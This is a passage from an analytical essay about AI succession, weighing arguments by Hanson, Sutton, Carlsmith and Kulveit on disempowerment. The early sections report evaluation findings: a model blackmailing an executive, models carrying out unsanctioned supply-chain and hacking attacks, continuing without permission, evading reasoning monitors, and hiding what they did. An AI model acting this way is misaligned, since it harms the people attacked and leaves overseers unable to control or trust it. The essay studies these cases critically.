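| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The right-hand column gives reason for optimism, since the newer models, apart from Mythos 5, mostly do much better. The other column shows no such trend. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse there than the older Opus 4.6.

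Anthropic advises caution about these figures. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad conduct, and in every harmful run the model correctly wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. It is unclear whether such suspicions make bad conduct more or less likely. In the 2025 experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

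The evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. But AISI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the earlier models were Sol and GPT-5.5, and AISI stressed that its tests didn't attack any real systems.

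Astra's higher rate doesn't by itself show that it was more willing than Sol to attack, because the rate counts only successful attacks and Astra is a much better hacker. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 20 of every 100 runs. If Astra always succeeded and Sol succeeded half the time, Astra would carry out 20 attacks and Sol 10, even though they were equally willing. Astra may also have been more willing.

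OpenAI's own tests separate ability from inclination a little better. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, they found signs that it could. Without such instructions, it was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. So Astra may have become more able to misbehave but less inclined to. It may also behave better than Sol in ordinary work but worse in the rare situations that AISI simulated. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that in independent evaluations the model sometimes asked for permission and then continued without getting it.

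OpenAI itself reported a decline with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in these tests the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

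Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in reducing what the company calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Mint reports that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised conduct. A model that tries harder to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. In this case, greater skill at finishing tasks came with worse conduct, which contradicts the simple prediction that more capable models will follow people's wishes more closely.

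The episode supports LeCun's argument too, since engineers found the fault in a system well short of superintelligence and didn't release it. Other news has been better for the optimists. In August 2026, AI systems working as automated researchers mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they were assigned. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and rated its risk from misalignment as low. If AI can do much of the work of correcting AI, alignment methods might improve as fast as the models do. But somebody had already identified the failures that the automated researchers worked on. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, so other failures may also have gone unnoticed.

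### How much was the testers' fault?

Many of these incidents happened in poorly set up tests. In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases the same day.

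AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. The instructions named the networks they could attack, but OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told them what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open access and no filters attacked real targets. In a passage Willison quotes, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. It also said that the attempts had failed and, as far as it knew, had done no harm. But AISI doesn't blame only its set-up, and it calls what happened "alignment failures" in the title of its 23 October 2026 follow-up on Mythos 5.

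In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the AI companies. He says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether it is possible, and that making today's language models bigger won't be nearly enough. Millions of programmers use AI agents every day with few problems, but in his account OpenAI added dangerous features to this fairly common technology, removed restrictions and released it in large numbers with poor containment, because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" but no catastrophe, and thinks ordinary research safety would prevent the mayhem.

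Newport is right that the harm was avoidable, and people who fear losing control should not ignore the evidence from everyday use that he mentions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on impossible tasks in a hacking test, and most people don't use agents that way. One of his readers replied that companies have to test agents under such conditions because competitors and criminals will run them that way regardless.

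His explanation also doesn't account for why some models do more harm than others in the same set-up, even when the people who built it are to blame for the harm. Anthropic still says that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But when it put its models through the same impossible exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Sonnet 5 in 12%.

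## Is succession by AI an ordinary change of generations?

Suppose AI systems do end up with values that people today would reject. The economist Robin Hanson thinks our human descendants would have ended up with such values too, so AI is less special than people assume. In posts from 2023 and 2026, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans are culturally plastic. Anthropologists have found societies with very different attitudes to family, work, sex, religion and war.
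2. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly followed technological and economic change.
3. That pace will probably increase more than fifty-fold in the next century or so.
4. So even without AI, our descendants would soon be "unaligned" with us. Some of them would arrive while we were still alive, and they would be more powerful than we were.
5. AIs will inherit our culture, so they are our descendants as well.
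6. Descendants have always changed their values and come to win most conflicts with their living ancestors. To stop AIs from doing the same, we would need powers over descendants that no earlier generation has had.

In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), Hanson concludes that most of the issues people have with AI are really issues with the future, which AI might only bring sooner. He also thinks much of the worry about AI is a general fear of change, but his argument could be sound even if he were wrong about that.

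### Two thousand years of change in one lifetime

If change sped up fifty-fold, the change that now takes thirty years, about the age gap between parents and their children, would take a little over seven months. A woman who lived another forty years would see 2,000 years' worth of change at the present rate. That is more than the world has changed since the Roman Empire, because for most of that time it changed more slowly than it does now.

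Hanson's forecast rests on economic history. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his prediction that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may start doubling every few months at some point in the next few centuries. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a series of debates in which Hanson said that the economy has sped up like this before. Twenty thousand years ago it doubled about every 250,000 years, and a few hundred years ago about every 1,000 years. The doubling time therefore fell roughly 250-fold, then 67-fold to reach today's fifteen years. Another fifty-fold drop, to 3.6 months, would be the smallest of the three.

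Two earlier jumps are not much to base a forecast on. Values also may not change as quickly as the economy grows. The economy now doubles about 67 times as fast as it did before industrialization, but nobody has shown that people's values have sped up by the same amount.

The economy also seems unlikely to double every few months without AI, because children take about twenty years to raise and a human workforce can't grow that quickly. If the speed-up needs AI, a world without it would keep changing at about the present rate. Values would still drift, but the strangest results would come centuries from now, when nobody alive today would see them. So someone who worries about her own old age, or her children's, has more reason to single out AI than someone who cares as much about people a thousand years from now as about people alive today.

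### Are AIs our descendants?

*2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”* reprints Hanson's reply to a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They had warned of machines that would be superior to us in manufacturing, science, charisma and strategy, and that we couldn't negotiate with because we would have nothing to offer. Hanson replaced "machines" with "descendants" in a quotation of their warning, and said it doesn't matter much whether our descendants are machines or meat. The person who reprinted his reply objects that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, and nobody thinks we should treat those like children.

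Hanson argues that AIs, unlike bombs, inherit things from us. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs tendencies to value friendship, laughter, music, law and democracy, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. So he thinks AIs are "literally our descendants". He says that fighting them on instinct because they are strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake, since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones.

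Hanson compares AIs to people who settle in space. Someone might want to stop anyone from leaving Earth, because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might even kill everyone on Earth. He thinks this person would be taking sides in a rivalry that doesn't exist yet. The future space settlers would all be descendants of people now on Earth, so people today have no general evolutionary reason to prefer the descendants who stay. He thinks preferring human minds to AI minds is the same mistake, because AIs are also our descendants and will spread out into the space of possible minds.

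Hanson allows an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. With AI, this exception seems to cover nearly everyone, because a person's granddaughter might move to Mars but can't become an AI. Only her culture could continue in an AI, so the analogy works only if AIs really do inherit our culture. Even if they do, an evolutionary mistake need not be a mistake by our own standards, as the example of contraception shows.

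In one of the debates that Lantz paraphrases, Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubted that AIs inherit much from us. Hanson told her that ChatGPT cares whether *Star Trek* is better than *Star Wars*, because people made it care. She said it could briefly pretend to care. He replied that its descendants really would care, and would carry on our old arguments forever. But Hanson also expects descendants to become very weird to us. Grace said that a vast inheritance might then go to beings so altered that she would see nothing of value in them. Hanson answered that having descendants always carries this risk, and that our ancestors took the same risk with us.

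### Shared bodies and upbringing

Grace proposed that a few core values, such as experiencing happiness, have stayed much the same while others changed. Hanson said ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. She then suggested that AIs could have any values but humans couldn't, perhaps because we are a particular kind of animal. He replied that anthropology shows how malleable humans are, and later added that we don't know which of our values are fundamental. For example, we may want money so that people will like us, or the reverse.

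But cultures seem to vary within limits. A Viking and a modern Dane would disagree about slavery, revenge and God, but both feel hunger and pain, and both spent years as small children in need of affection. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AI systems wouldn't need to share them. One of his readers quotes Hanson conceding that AI could in principle have any possible values. But Hanson expects AIs to take on social roles close to humans' at first, and he adds that genetic engineering may widen the range of human values too.

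Hanson expects the market to give AIs something like an upbringing, because AIs that act as if they share our values will sell better. He thinks we raise children in a similar way, by pressing them to act as if they had our values until they do. Companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude from this that AIs will have values like ours. A boy who is made to share his sweets already knows what it is like to go without, which helps the lesson sink in. A machine might learn only to share when someone is grading it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company that wanted to sell well-behaved products, so that incentive doesn't guarantee good behavior.

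Our bodies limit what humans value, but nothing comparable has to limit what an AI values. Succession by AI could therefore differ in kind from an ordinary change of generations. How much AIs will differ from us in practice depends on how people train them.

### Speed and the size of the gap

Change can become too fast for the arrangements people use to cope with it, even though speed is a difference of degree and Hanson can fairly say that people have long complained about the pace of change. With a fifty-fold speed-up, two hundred years' worth of change would happen between one American presidential election and the next.

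Hanson told another critic that he didn't expect change to happen faster than we could adapt. The critic asked who "we" were, and Hanson answered that he meant whoever was dominant in the economy. If AIs do most of the work and make most of the decisions, the economy could adapt well without people adapting at all.

Hanson also thinks the gap in values is a matter of degree. *Regulating Infinity* (Hanson, 2014) describes the standard nightmare, in which a single AI suddenly becomes very powerful and stops being friendly, as a combination of faster growth and more changeable values. Later he called the paperclip maximiser a "cartoonish extreme" that no evolutionary process would favour. He also doubts that people can say how much change would be too much, and he sees no principle for setting a limit. Someone who loves a song might accept losing it if people still enjoyed hip hop, losing hip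 hop if they still enjoyed music, and losing music if they still enjoyed something complex and skilful that was a bit like it.

Grace drew the line at a future in which all that happened was that a number in a ledger got bigger. She was pretty sure it would leave out whatever she cared about, though she couldn't say exactly what that was. Hanson's other critic said he would be mostly fine with a galactic civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. He thought the average ancient Greek would, after the shock, see a lot of good in our world. Hanson replied by listing things that would bother people from the past, such as our neglect of their gods, our disrespect for elders, our promiscuity and our command over nature.

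Both could be right, since an ancient Greek might be appalled by our religion and delighted that so few of our children die. That would still be very different from a future with nobody in it to feel either. Even if succession by AI differs from an ordinary change of generations only in degree, the difference could be disastrous, just as a large enough dose of a drug kills the patient.

Hanson asks people who fear AIs more than future humans how sure they are that human descendants wouldn't kill earlier generations. A commenter on his 2012 reply says that people have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. In nearly every society, young adults have been strong enough to kill their elderly parents, but very few have done so. This record is reassuring about human descendants, but it applies to AIs only if they resemble us in whatever has kept the elderly safe.

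### Copies, and one system or many

A medical school takes years to train one doctor, but once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as it has computers for. Children also arrive gradually, and adults outnumber them at first. Thousands of families raise them, so one family's mistakes don't spread very far. A flaw in an AI system could appear in a million copies on the day of its release.

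Hanson accepts that the number of AIs could grow very fast, and expects that once they can replace almost all human labour, human wages will fall to the cost of running an AI. He regards this as a return to normal, since population growth kept wages near subsistence for most of history. The past few centuries have been an exception because wealth grew faster than population. He therefore thinks people should want to insure themselves now against suddenly losing their jobs.

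Hanson's advice may be good, but the old subsistence wage had to keep labourers alive, or there would have been none. He himself says the AI subsistence wage would be well below the human one. Faster population growth would differ from the past in degree, but a normal wage too low for any human to live on would be new.

Hanson agrees that it matters whether there is one AI or many. He says a single AI that suddenly conquered the world would be less likely than a world of many AIs to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans. But he finds this scenario implausible, because that AI would have to overwhelm all the other AIs as well as humanity. He also doubts that AIs would see themselves as one side, just as clever people don't band together against everyone else, since they want different things and have friends and rivals of every sort.

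If Hanson is right about this, a world of many AIs would look more like an ordinary change of generations, with the AIs inheriting old alliances and quarrels. Rule by a single system would be unlike any earlier succession. But many AIs could still cooperate in ways their makers didn't intend. The 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had no grudge against humans, and needed only a shared problem and a way to exchange messages.

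### Would the old keep their property and their lives?

Hanson thinks our successors don't need to share our values if they share our laws. In *Prefer law to values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A British couple who retire to Portugal may have no useful skills and may not share their neighbours' religion, but they will be fine if the neighbours respect their property. *Chalmers Reply #2* suggests that robots might respect our property too. If contract enforcement is deeply entrenched, our descendants should be reluctant to break even some contracts, for fear that the whole practice would collapse.

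Guive Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He says violent expropriation is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next. He wants AIs to own property so that they have a stake in the legal system. That stake could replace part of what protects old people in human society. Young people have an interest in keeping pensions safe because they expect to be old one day. An AI won't grow old, but newer models could make it obsolete, and then it would want its own property to be safe.

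Salib and Goldstein (2026), writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, think present law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. They argue that the two are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AIs some basic rights that corporations already have, such as the right to make contracts and hold property, so that peaceful trade is worth more to both sides.

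People who fear that their own property will be taken next have a reason to protect other people's, but that reason is weaker when everyone can see where the taking will stop. In the 1530s Henry VIII closed the English monasteries and took their land. Property law survived, and the people who bought the land held it very securely because they didn't belong to the group being dispossessed. AIs could similarly take property from humans and go on respecting each other's. Many of the monks did get pensions, and Hanson hopes for roughly the same for obsolete minds, which he thinks might retire peacefully to some margin and live off their investments. But he admits that this is far from assured if culture changes as much in a decade as it would in a thousand years at present rates.

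The risk that successors will rob their predecessors is old. When one human generation replaces another, though, the judges, police officers and soldiers are the children and grandchildren of the people they might rob. If AIs did those jobs, people would have to rely on laws that no human enforced.

### When institutions no longer need people

Muehlhauser and Salamon also warned that we would have nothing to offer. Replacing "machines" with "descendants" works least well for this warning. A man of ninety may have nothing to offer that his grandchildren can't provide for themselves, but his grandchildren are human, so the country still needs human beings.

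Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' need for people has given people more influence than they realise. People steer institutions openly by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions just by being necessary, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so a country that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Dictators have also needed people to staff the secret police, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer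 Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

The nearest thing to a test case is the rentier state, which lives off something like oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can become more independent of their citizens, because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite while people who pay no tax take less part in politics. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found the oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Its example suggests that good institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its citizens, but it doesn't show that they would survive if the state didn't need its citizens at all.

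When one human generation dies, the next takes over its work and its bargaining power. A medieval king who depended on archers would later depend on their sons. Machines have displaced many workers since then, but each machine took over a fairly narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic. An accountant with a calculator still had to know what to calculate. AI might take over that part as well, along with whatever job the accountant moved to next. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while automation is under way and then collapse before it is complete, so a few good years for workers would be weak evidence about what came next.

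Retired people are a possible counterexample to the idea that people must be useful to have power. In rich democracies they do little paid work, yet governments treat them fairly well and politicians are afraid of them. But they live on taxes and profits that depend on younger workers, and those workers love some of them, can vote, and expect to retire themselves. If everyone were retired, there would be no human workers to support their pensions.

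Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A creed that killed or ruined all its followers would tend to die out with them, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limited the harm any ideology could do. If AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology hostile to humans could flourish without human believers. The paper's example of an idea that machines help to preserve is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting, though this has done little harm so far.

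### Who would lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, accepts the point about culture but disputes the economic argument. Humans would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and computers. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to those owners. If AIs did earn wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. So if AIs do what their owners want, power would be concentrated in a few people but would stay with humans. The author guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Presidents and the heads of AI companies could have truthful AI advisers to warn them what was coming, and they would be few enough to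 strike a deal.

This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is little comfort to most people. Someone who owns no shares would lose her bargaining power whether it went to machines or to a few dozen executives. Sutton told Patel that most people have little influence anyway, since they don't control nation states or atom bombs. But people with little individual influence have often had some collectively, because they could stop working.

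The notes also suggest that gradual problems leave time to respond, because people could see what was going wrong and use AI to help fix it. Kulveit and colleagues expect each remedy to create a new weakness. If wages disappear, for example, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for revenue, which would give it power over them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes how people say that the state will handle the economic problem, that culture and democratic institutions will handle the political one, and that the economy or the government will help with the cultural one.

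*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, a whole society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. The paper predicts that people will form opinions about AI, organise against it and perhaps change course before the disaster arrives, because people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. For example, customers who think a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. The paper also cites the historian Alex Roland's view that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

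This seems right about the early stages, when strikes and elections would still work. It is less convincing about the later stages, because people would be losing the leverage they need to oppose the change. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it could put pressure on anyone. If both papers are right, people would have the most power to resist while the damage was still small and easy to dismiss.

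Dependence is the clearest difference of kind among those proposed. Every earlier succession replaced people with people, who were needed as much as their parents had been, but AI might gradually end the need for people, one job at a time. Hanson proposes that people protect themselves against the loss of wages by owning assets or buying insurance. This could work as long as somebody enforces their claims, which humans have always done until now.

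### If human values would drift too

Hanson argues that values drift, so that even without AI our descendants would eventually care about nothing we value, and he concludes that AI is nothing special. Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right about drift, we have a second thing to worry about. If we care whether the future is good, and both human and AI descendants would make it worthless by default, we have a reason to try to influence both.

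If a doctor tells a smoker that the asbestos in his house would probably give him lung cancer anyway, that isn't a reason for him to keep smoking, and he should deal with the asbestos as well.

Hanson's best reply is to ask how we would feel if the ancient Greeks had kept control of our values. We are glad they didn't, he argues, so we should leave our descendants free as well. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test. Almost anyone is glad not to have had different values, and if we carelessly created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood everything that had happened. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would come to see that it was wrong and be relieved that he hadn't been able to preserve it.

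This defence of leaving descendants free assumes that values changed partly for good reasons, but Hanson says that arguments are a fairly weak source of changes in values. If the Greeks would still be horrified after hearing all our reasons, it is hard to see why we should accept having as little control over the future as they had. Hanson seems to recommend that we accept a future that would horrify us in the same way.

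Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about controlling the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to notice a tension there. Hanson has called those who want such control "value totalitarians", because they would need global power to stop anyone from creating descendants with unapproved values. But he wrote in 2012 that their view deserved to be among the options. People who agree that value drift would be terrible could still disagree about whether the power needed to stop it would be worse.

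Patel makes Carlsmith's point more simply with the example of a coming generation of Nazis. A German father in 1930 who saw his sons marching with the Hitler Youth had good reason to fear what they would do with the country, even though they were plainly his descendants. So even if Hanson establishes that AIs are our descendants, we would still need to know what kind of descendants they are.

The example also supports Hanson's view a little, because it shows that human biology and a loving home don't guarantee decent values. But it counts against the idea that an ordinary change of generations is nothing to fear. Most generational changes have gone tolerably well, and we would want evidence that succession by AI will too.

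### Has any generation chosen its future?

Garfinkel objects to the way people often describe the danger, as humanity losing control of its future, because in one sense humanity has never had that control. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that it would bring larger states, widespread slavery, more disease and stricter hierarchies. A family planted barley just to get through the winter. He says "no generation ever really gets to choose the future" as long as people compete strongly or cultures drift at random.

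He suggests three clearer versions of the worry:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- People in the future might be unusually dissatisfied with their world.
- Humanity might have a rare chance to coordinate and take control of its future, and miss it.

Garfinkel notes that each of these could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users wanted. He compares the third to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons, which failed because of politics, not the design of the bombs. The third is a worry only if we expect people to choose a better future than the one they would otherwise get.

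One of his readers answers that we can lose the potential to control the future even if we have never used it. A child born in a prison has never been free, but she still loses something if the guards brick up the door.

Garfinkel separates whether the outcome will be worse from whether we will have less freedom to choose it. He thinks the result of the AI revolution could be much worse by our standards than farming was by the standards of hunter-gatherers. Hanson's argument is strongest on freedom, since the early farmers didn't choose their future and we may not choose ours. But the farmers needed each other to bring in the harvest, and every ruler who taxed them needed their labor, which gave them leverage. People who had lost that leverage would have less say over their own lives than the farmers did, even if neither group had ever controlled the long-run future.

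## Is the fear a refusal to accept inevitable change?

If no generation has ever controlled the long-run future, people who fear AI successors may just be struggling against something that nobody can prevent. Sutton gave Patel four reasons to expect that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed us:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how the world should be run.
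2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton adds that if we view AI as an inevitable step in the development of the universe, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

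The first step is true because there is no world government, but countries have sometimes agreed to stop doing something without one. From 1987 onwards, nearly all of them agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Stopping AI would be harder, because manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals and no country expected the chemicals to help it dominate the others.

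The second step is also plausible, since brains show that matter can be intelligent, but its timing is much less clear. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton once estimated a 25% chance of something like artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly the range of a human mind) by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

People might also build a superintelligence without understanding it. Sutton is proud of AI partly because he thinks it will show us what intelligence is. Parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, he says, but we will understand the minds we design. That hasn't happened so far. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity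 Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, credited the proof to the help of an "alien mind" that humans don't understand. If we build superintelligence without understanding it, AIs might still succeed us, but Sutton would lose one of his reasons for being proud of them.

### Could people stop before superintelligence?

Sutton's third step depends on what people choose to do, and competition makes it hard for any of them to stop. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) treats this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by not cooperating. In the same way, a whole stand at a football match may be on its feet because each person is trying to see over the one in front. Anyone who sits down alone loses their view, although they would all see just as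 well if they all sat. Nobody thinks the standing is inevitable, because the crowd could agree to sit.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described their situation in similar terms. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints their statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They don't ask anyone to stop or pause now, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

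Some companies have slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster progress, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Wang says that Meta delayed its Muse model for months to work on safety.

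Governments have done less. Before a summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. After the summit, Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks mentions this, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". None of these measures limits how capable an AI can become.

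Partial coordination could therefore delay superintelligence, but probably not prevent it forever. Sutton only claims that succession is inevitable "over time", so a delay of fifty years wouldn't prove him wrong. It would still matter a great deal to people alive now, just as treating pneumonia matters to patients who will die eventually anyway. A much shorter delay might matter too. Mowshowitz quotes someone who used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents were helping the best alignment researchers. He now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome.

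The belief that nobody can stop superintelligence may also help to make it true. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a man who builds AI at one of the big companies and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He says this isn't his preferred outcome, but that superintelligence is something "which we cannot stop at this point". He can't stop it alone, but he and his colleagues are among the few people who could stop it together. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Wang has criticised this attitude in his own industry, calling it "lazy" to think that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to develop it safely.

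Sutton sometimes writes as if people's choices do make a difference. He argues against limits on computing power, attempts to align AI with people's goals, and letters calling for a pause, because he sees them as centralised control driven by fear. Such measures could do harm even if they failed to prevent succession, but his opposition makes more sense if they might work. He prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit. An agreement between two rival countries to slow AI development at the same time seems to be a good example.

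### Does intelligence bring power?

Among humans, power depends only loosely on intelligence. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of other scientists on the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender before he used the bomb. They understood the weapon far better than most of the politicians and generals, but their petition made no difference. Power also depends on holding office, having money and allies, and wanting power.

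Like Hanania's examples, Szilard's case comes from within the human range, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence. Szilard also wasn't especially good at politics, and a superintelligence would be. Sutton likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The other parts include soldiers, factories and legal authority, which a new AI wouldn't have. But people might give it most of these because it was useful, even if it never asked for them.

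The fourth step is therefore plausible, but "inevitably" is too strong, because a superintelligence that had very limited goals, or that people managed to confine, might never gain much power.

People who fear superintelligence generally accept this step. Wang says it is hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are in every field. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, writes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the core argument for AI risk is that if we imagine minds significantly more powerful than ours, it is difficult to see why we would stay in control. Sutton told Patel something similar.

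After reading Wang's essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to ban artificial superintelligence. A ban is meant to prevent Sutton's third step, the creation of superintelligence, and would have little point unless his fourth were true. People who want a ban may overestimate what intelligence can do, but they accept the fourth step, that superior minds would gain power. Sceptics such as Hanania doubt it, which is one reason they aren't afraid.

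### What if succession really is inevitable?

Even if all four steps are correct, they leave open how good the outcome will be. Sutton told Patel that there could still be good, less good and bad outcomes, and that he was trying to be realistic and ask how we should feel. His conclusion also covers very different futures. If your great-granddaughter has a brain implant and helps to govern a country of people like her, that counts as succession by augmented humans. Succession by AI includes a future in which machines kill everyone and cover the Earth with data centres. Even if one or the other is inevitable, that gives us no reason to be indifferent about which one happens.

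Someone who becomes convinced that succession is inevitable has more reason to worry about what the successors will be like, because she can no longer hope that there won't be any. In the same way, a family living by a river can't stop the rain, but accepting that the river will rise makes them move the grandmother upstairs in time.

Inevitability is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that change should be voluntary. People can't freely agree to something that will happen whether or not they agree. He may mean that nobody should have to accept an implant or work for a machine, even if AIs have most of the power. That would be one of the better outcomes, but somebody would have to arrange it, and the AIs would have to respect the arrangement.

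Sutton's warning about entitlement is partly about how people judge the present. He told Patel that people who think things are going well are more suspicious of change, and that he thinks the present is "pretty bad" and humanity's record not very good. He has a point, since a comfortable professor in a rich country may want to preserve arrangements that serve billions of other people badly. But someone who thinks the present is bad can still reject what might replace it, just as a sick person can refuse an untested drug.

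The answer also depends on what people think they are entitled to. Expecting not to be killed, or to have some say in who rules us, is much more modest than the absurd expectation that the universe will suit us forever because we were here first. A developer who wants to knock down a house with a family inside can't answer the family's objections by telling them not to feel entitled.

Sutton's appeal to courage has a similar weakness. Firefighters need courage to enter a burning building, but they also wear breathing apparatus. BetaKit reports that Sutton thinks people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe are "out of line" and their concerns overblown. If he is right, that is a reason to relax, but it doesn't depend on courage.

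### Is it fear of the future?

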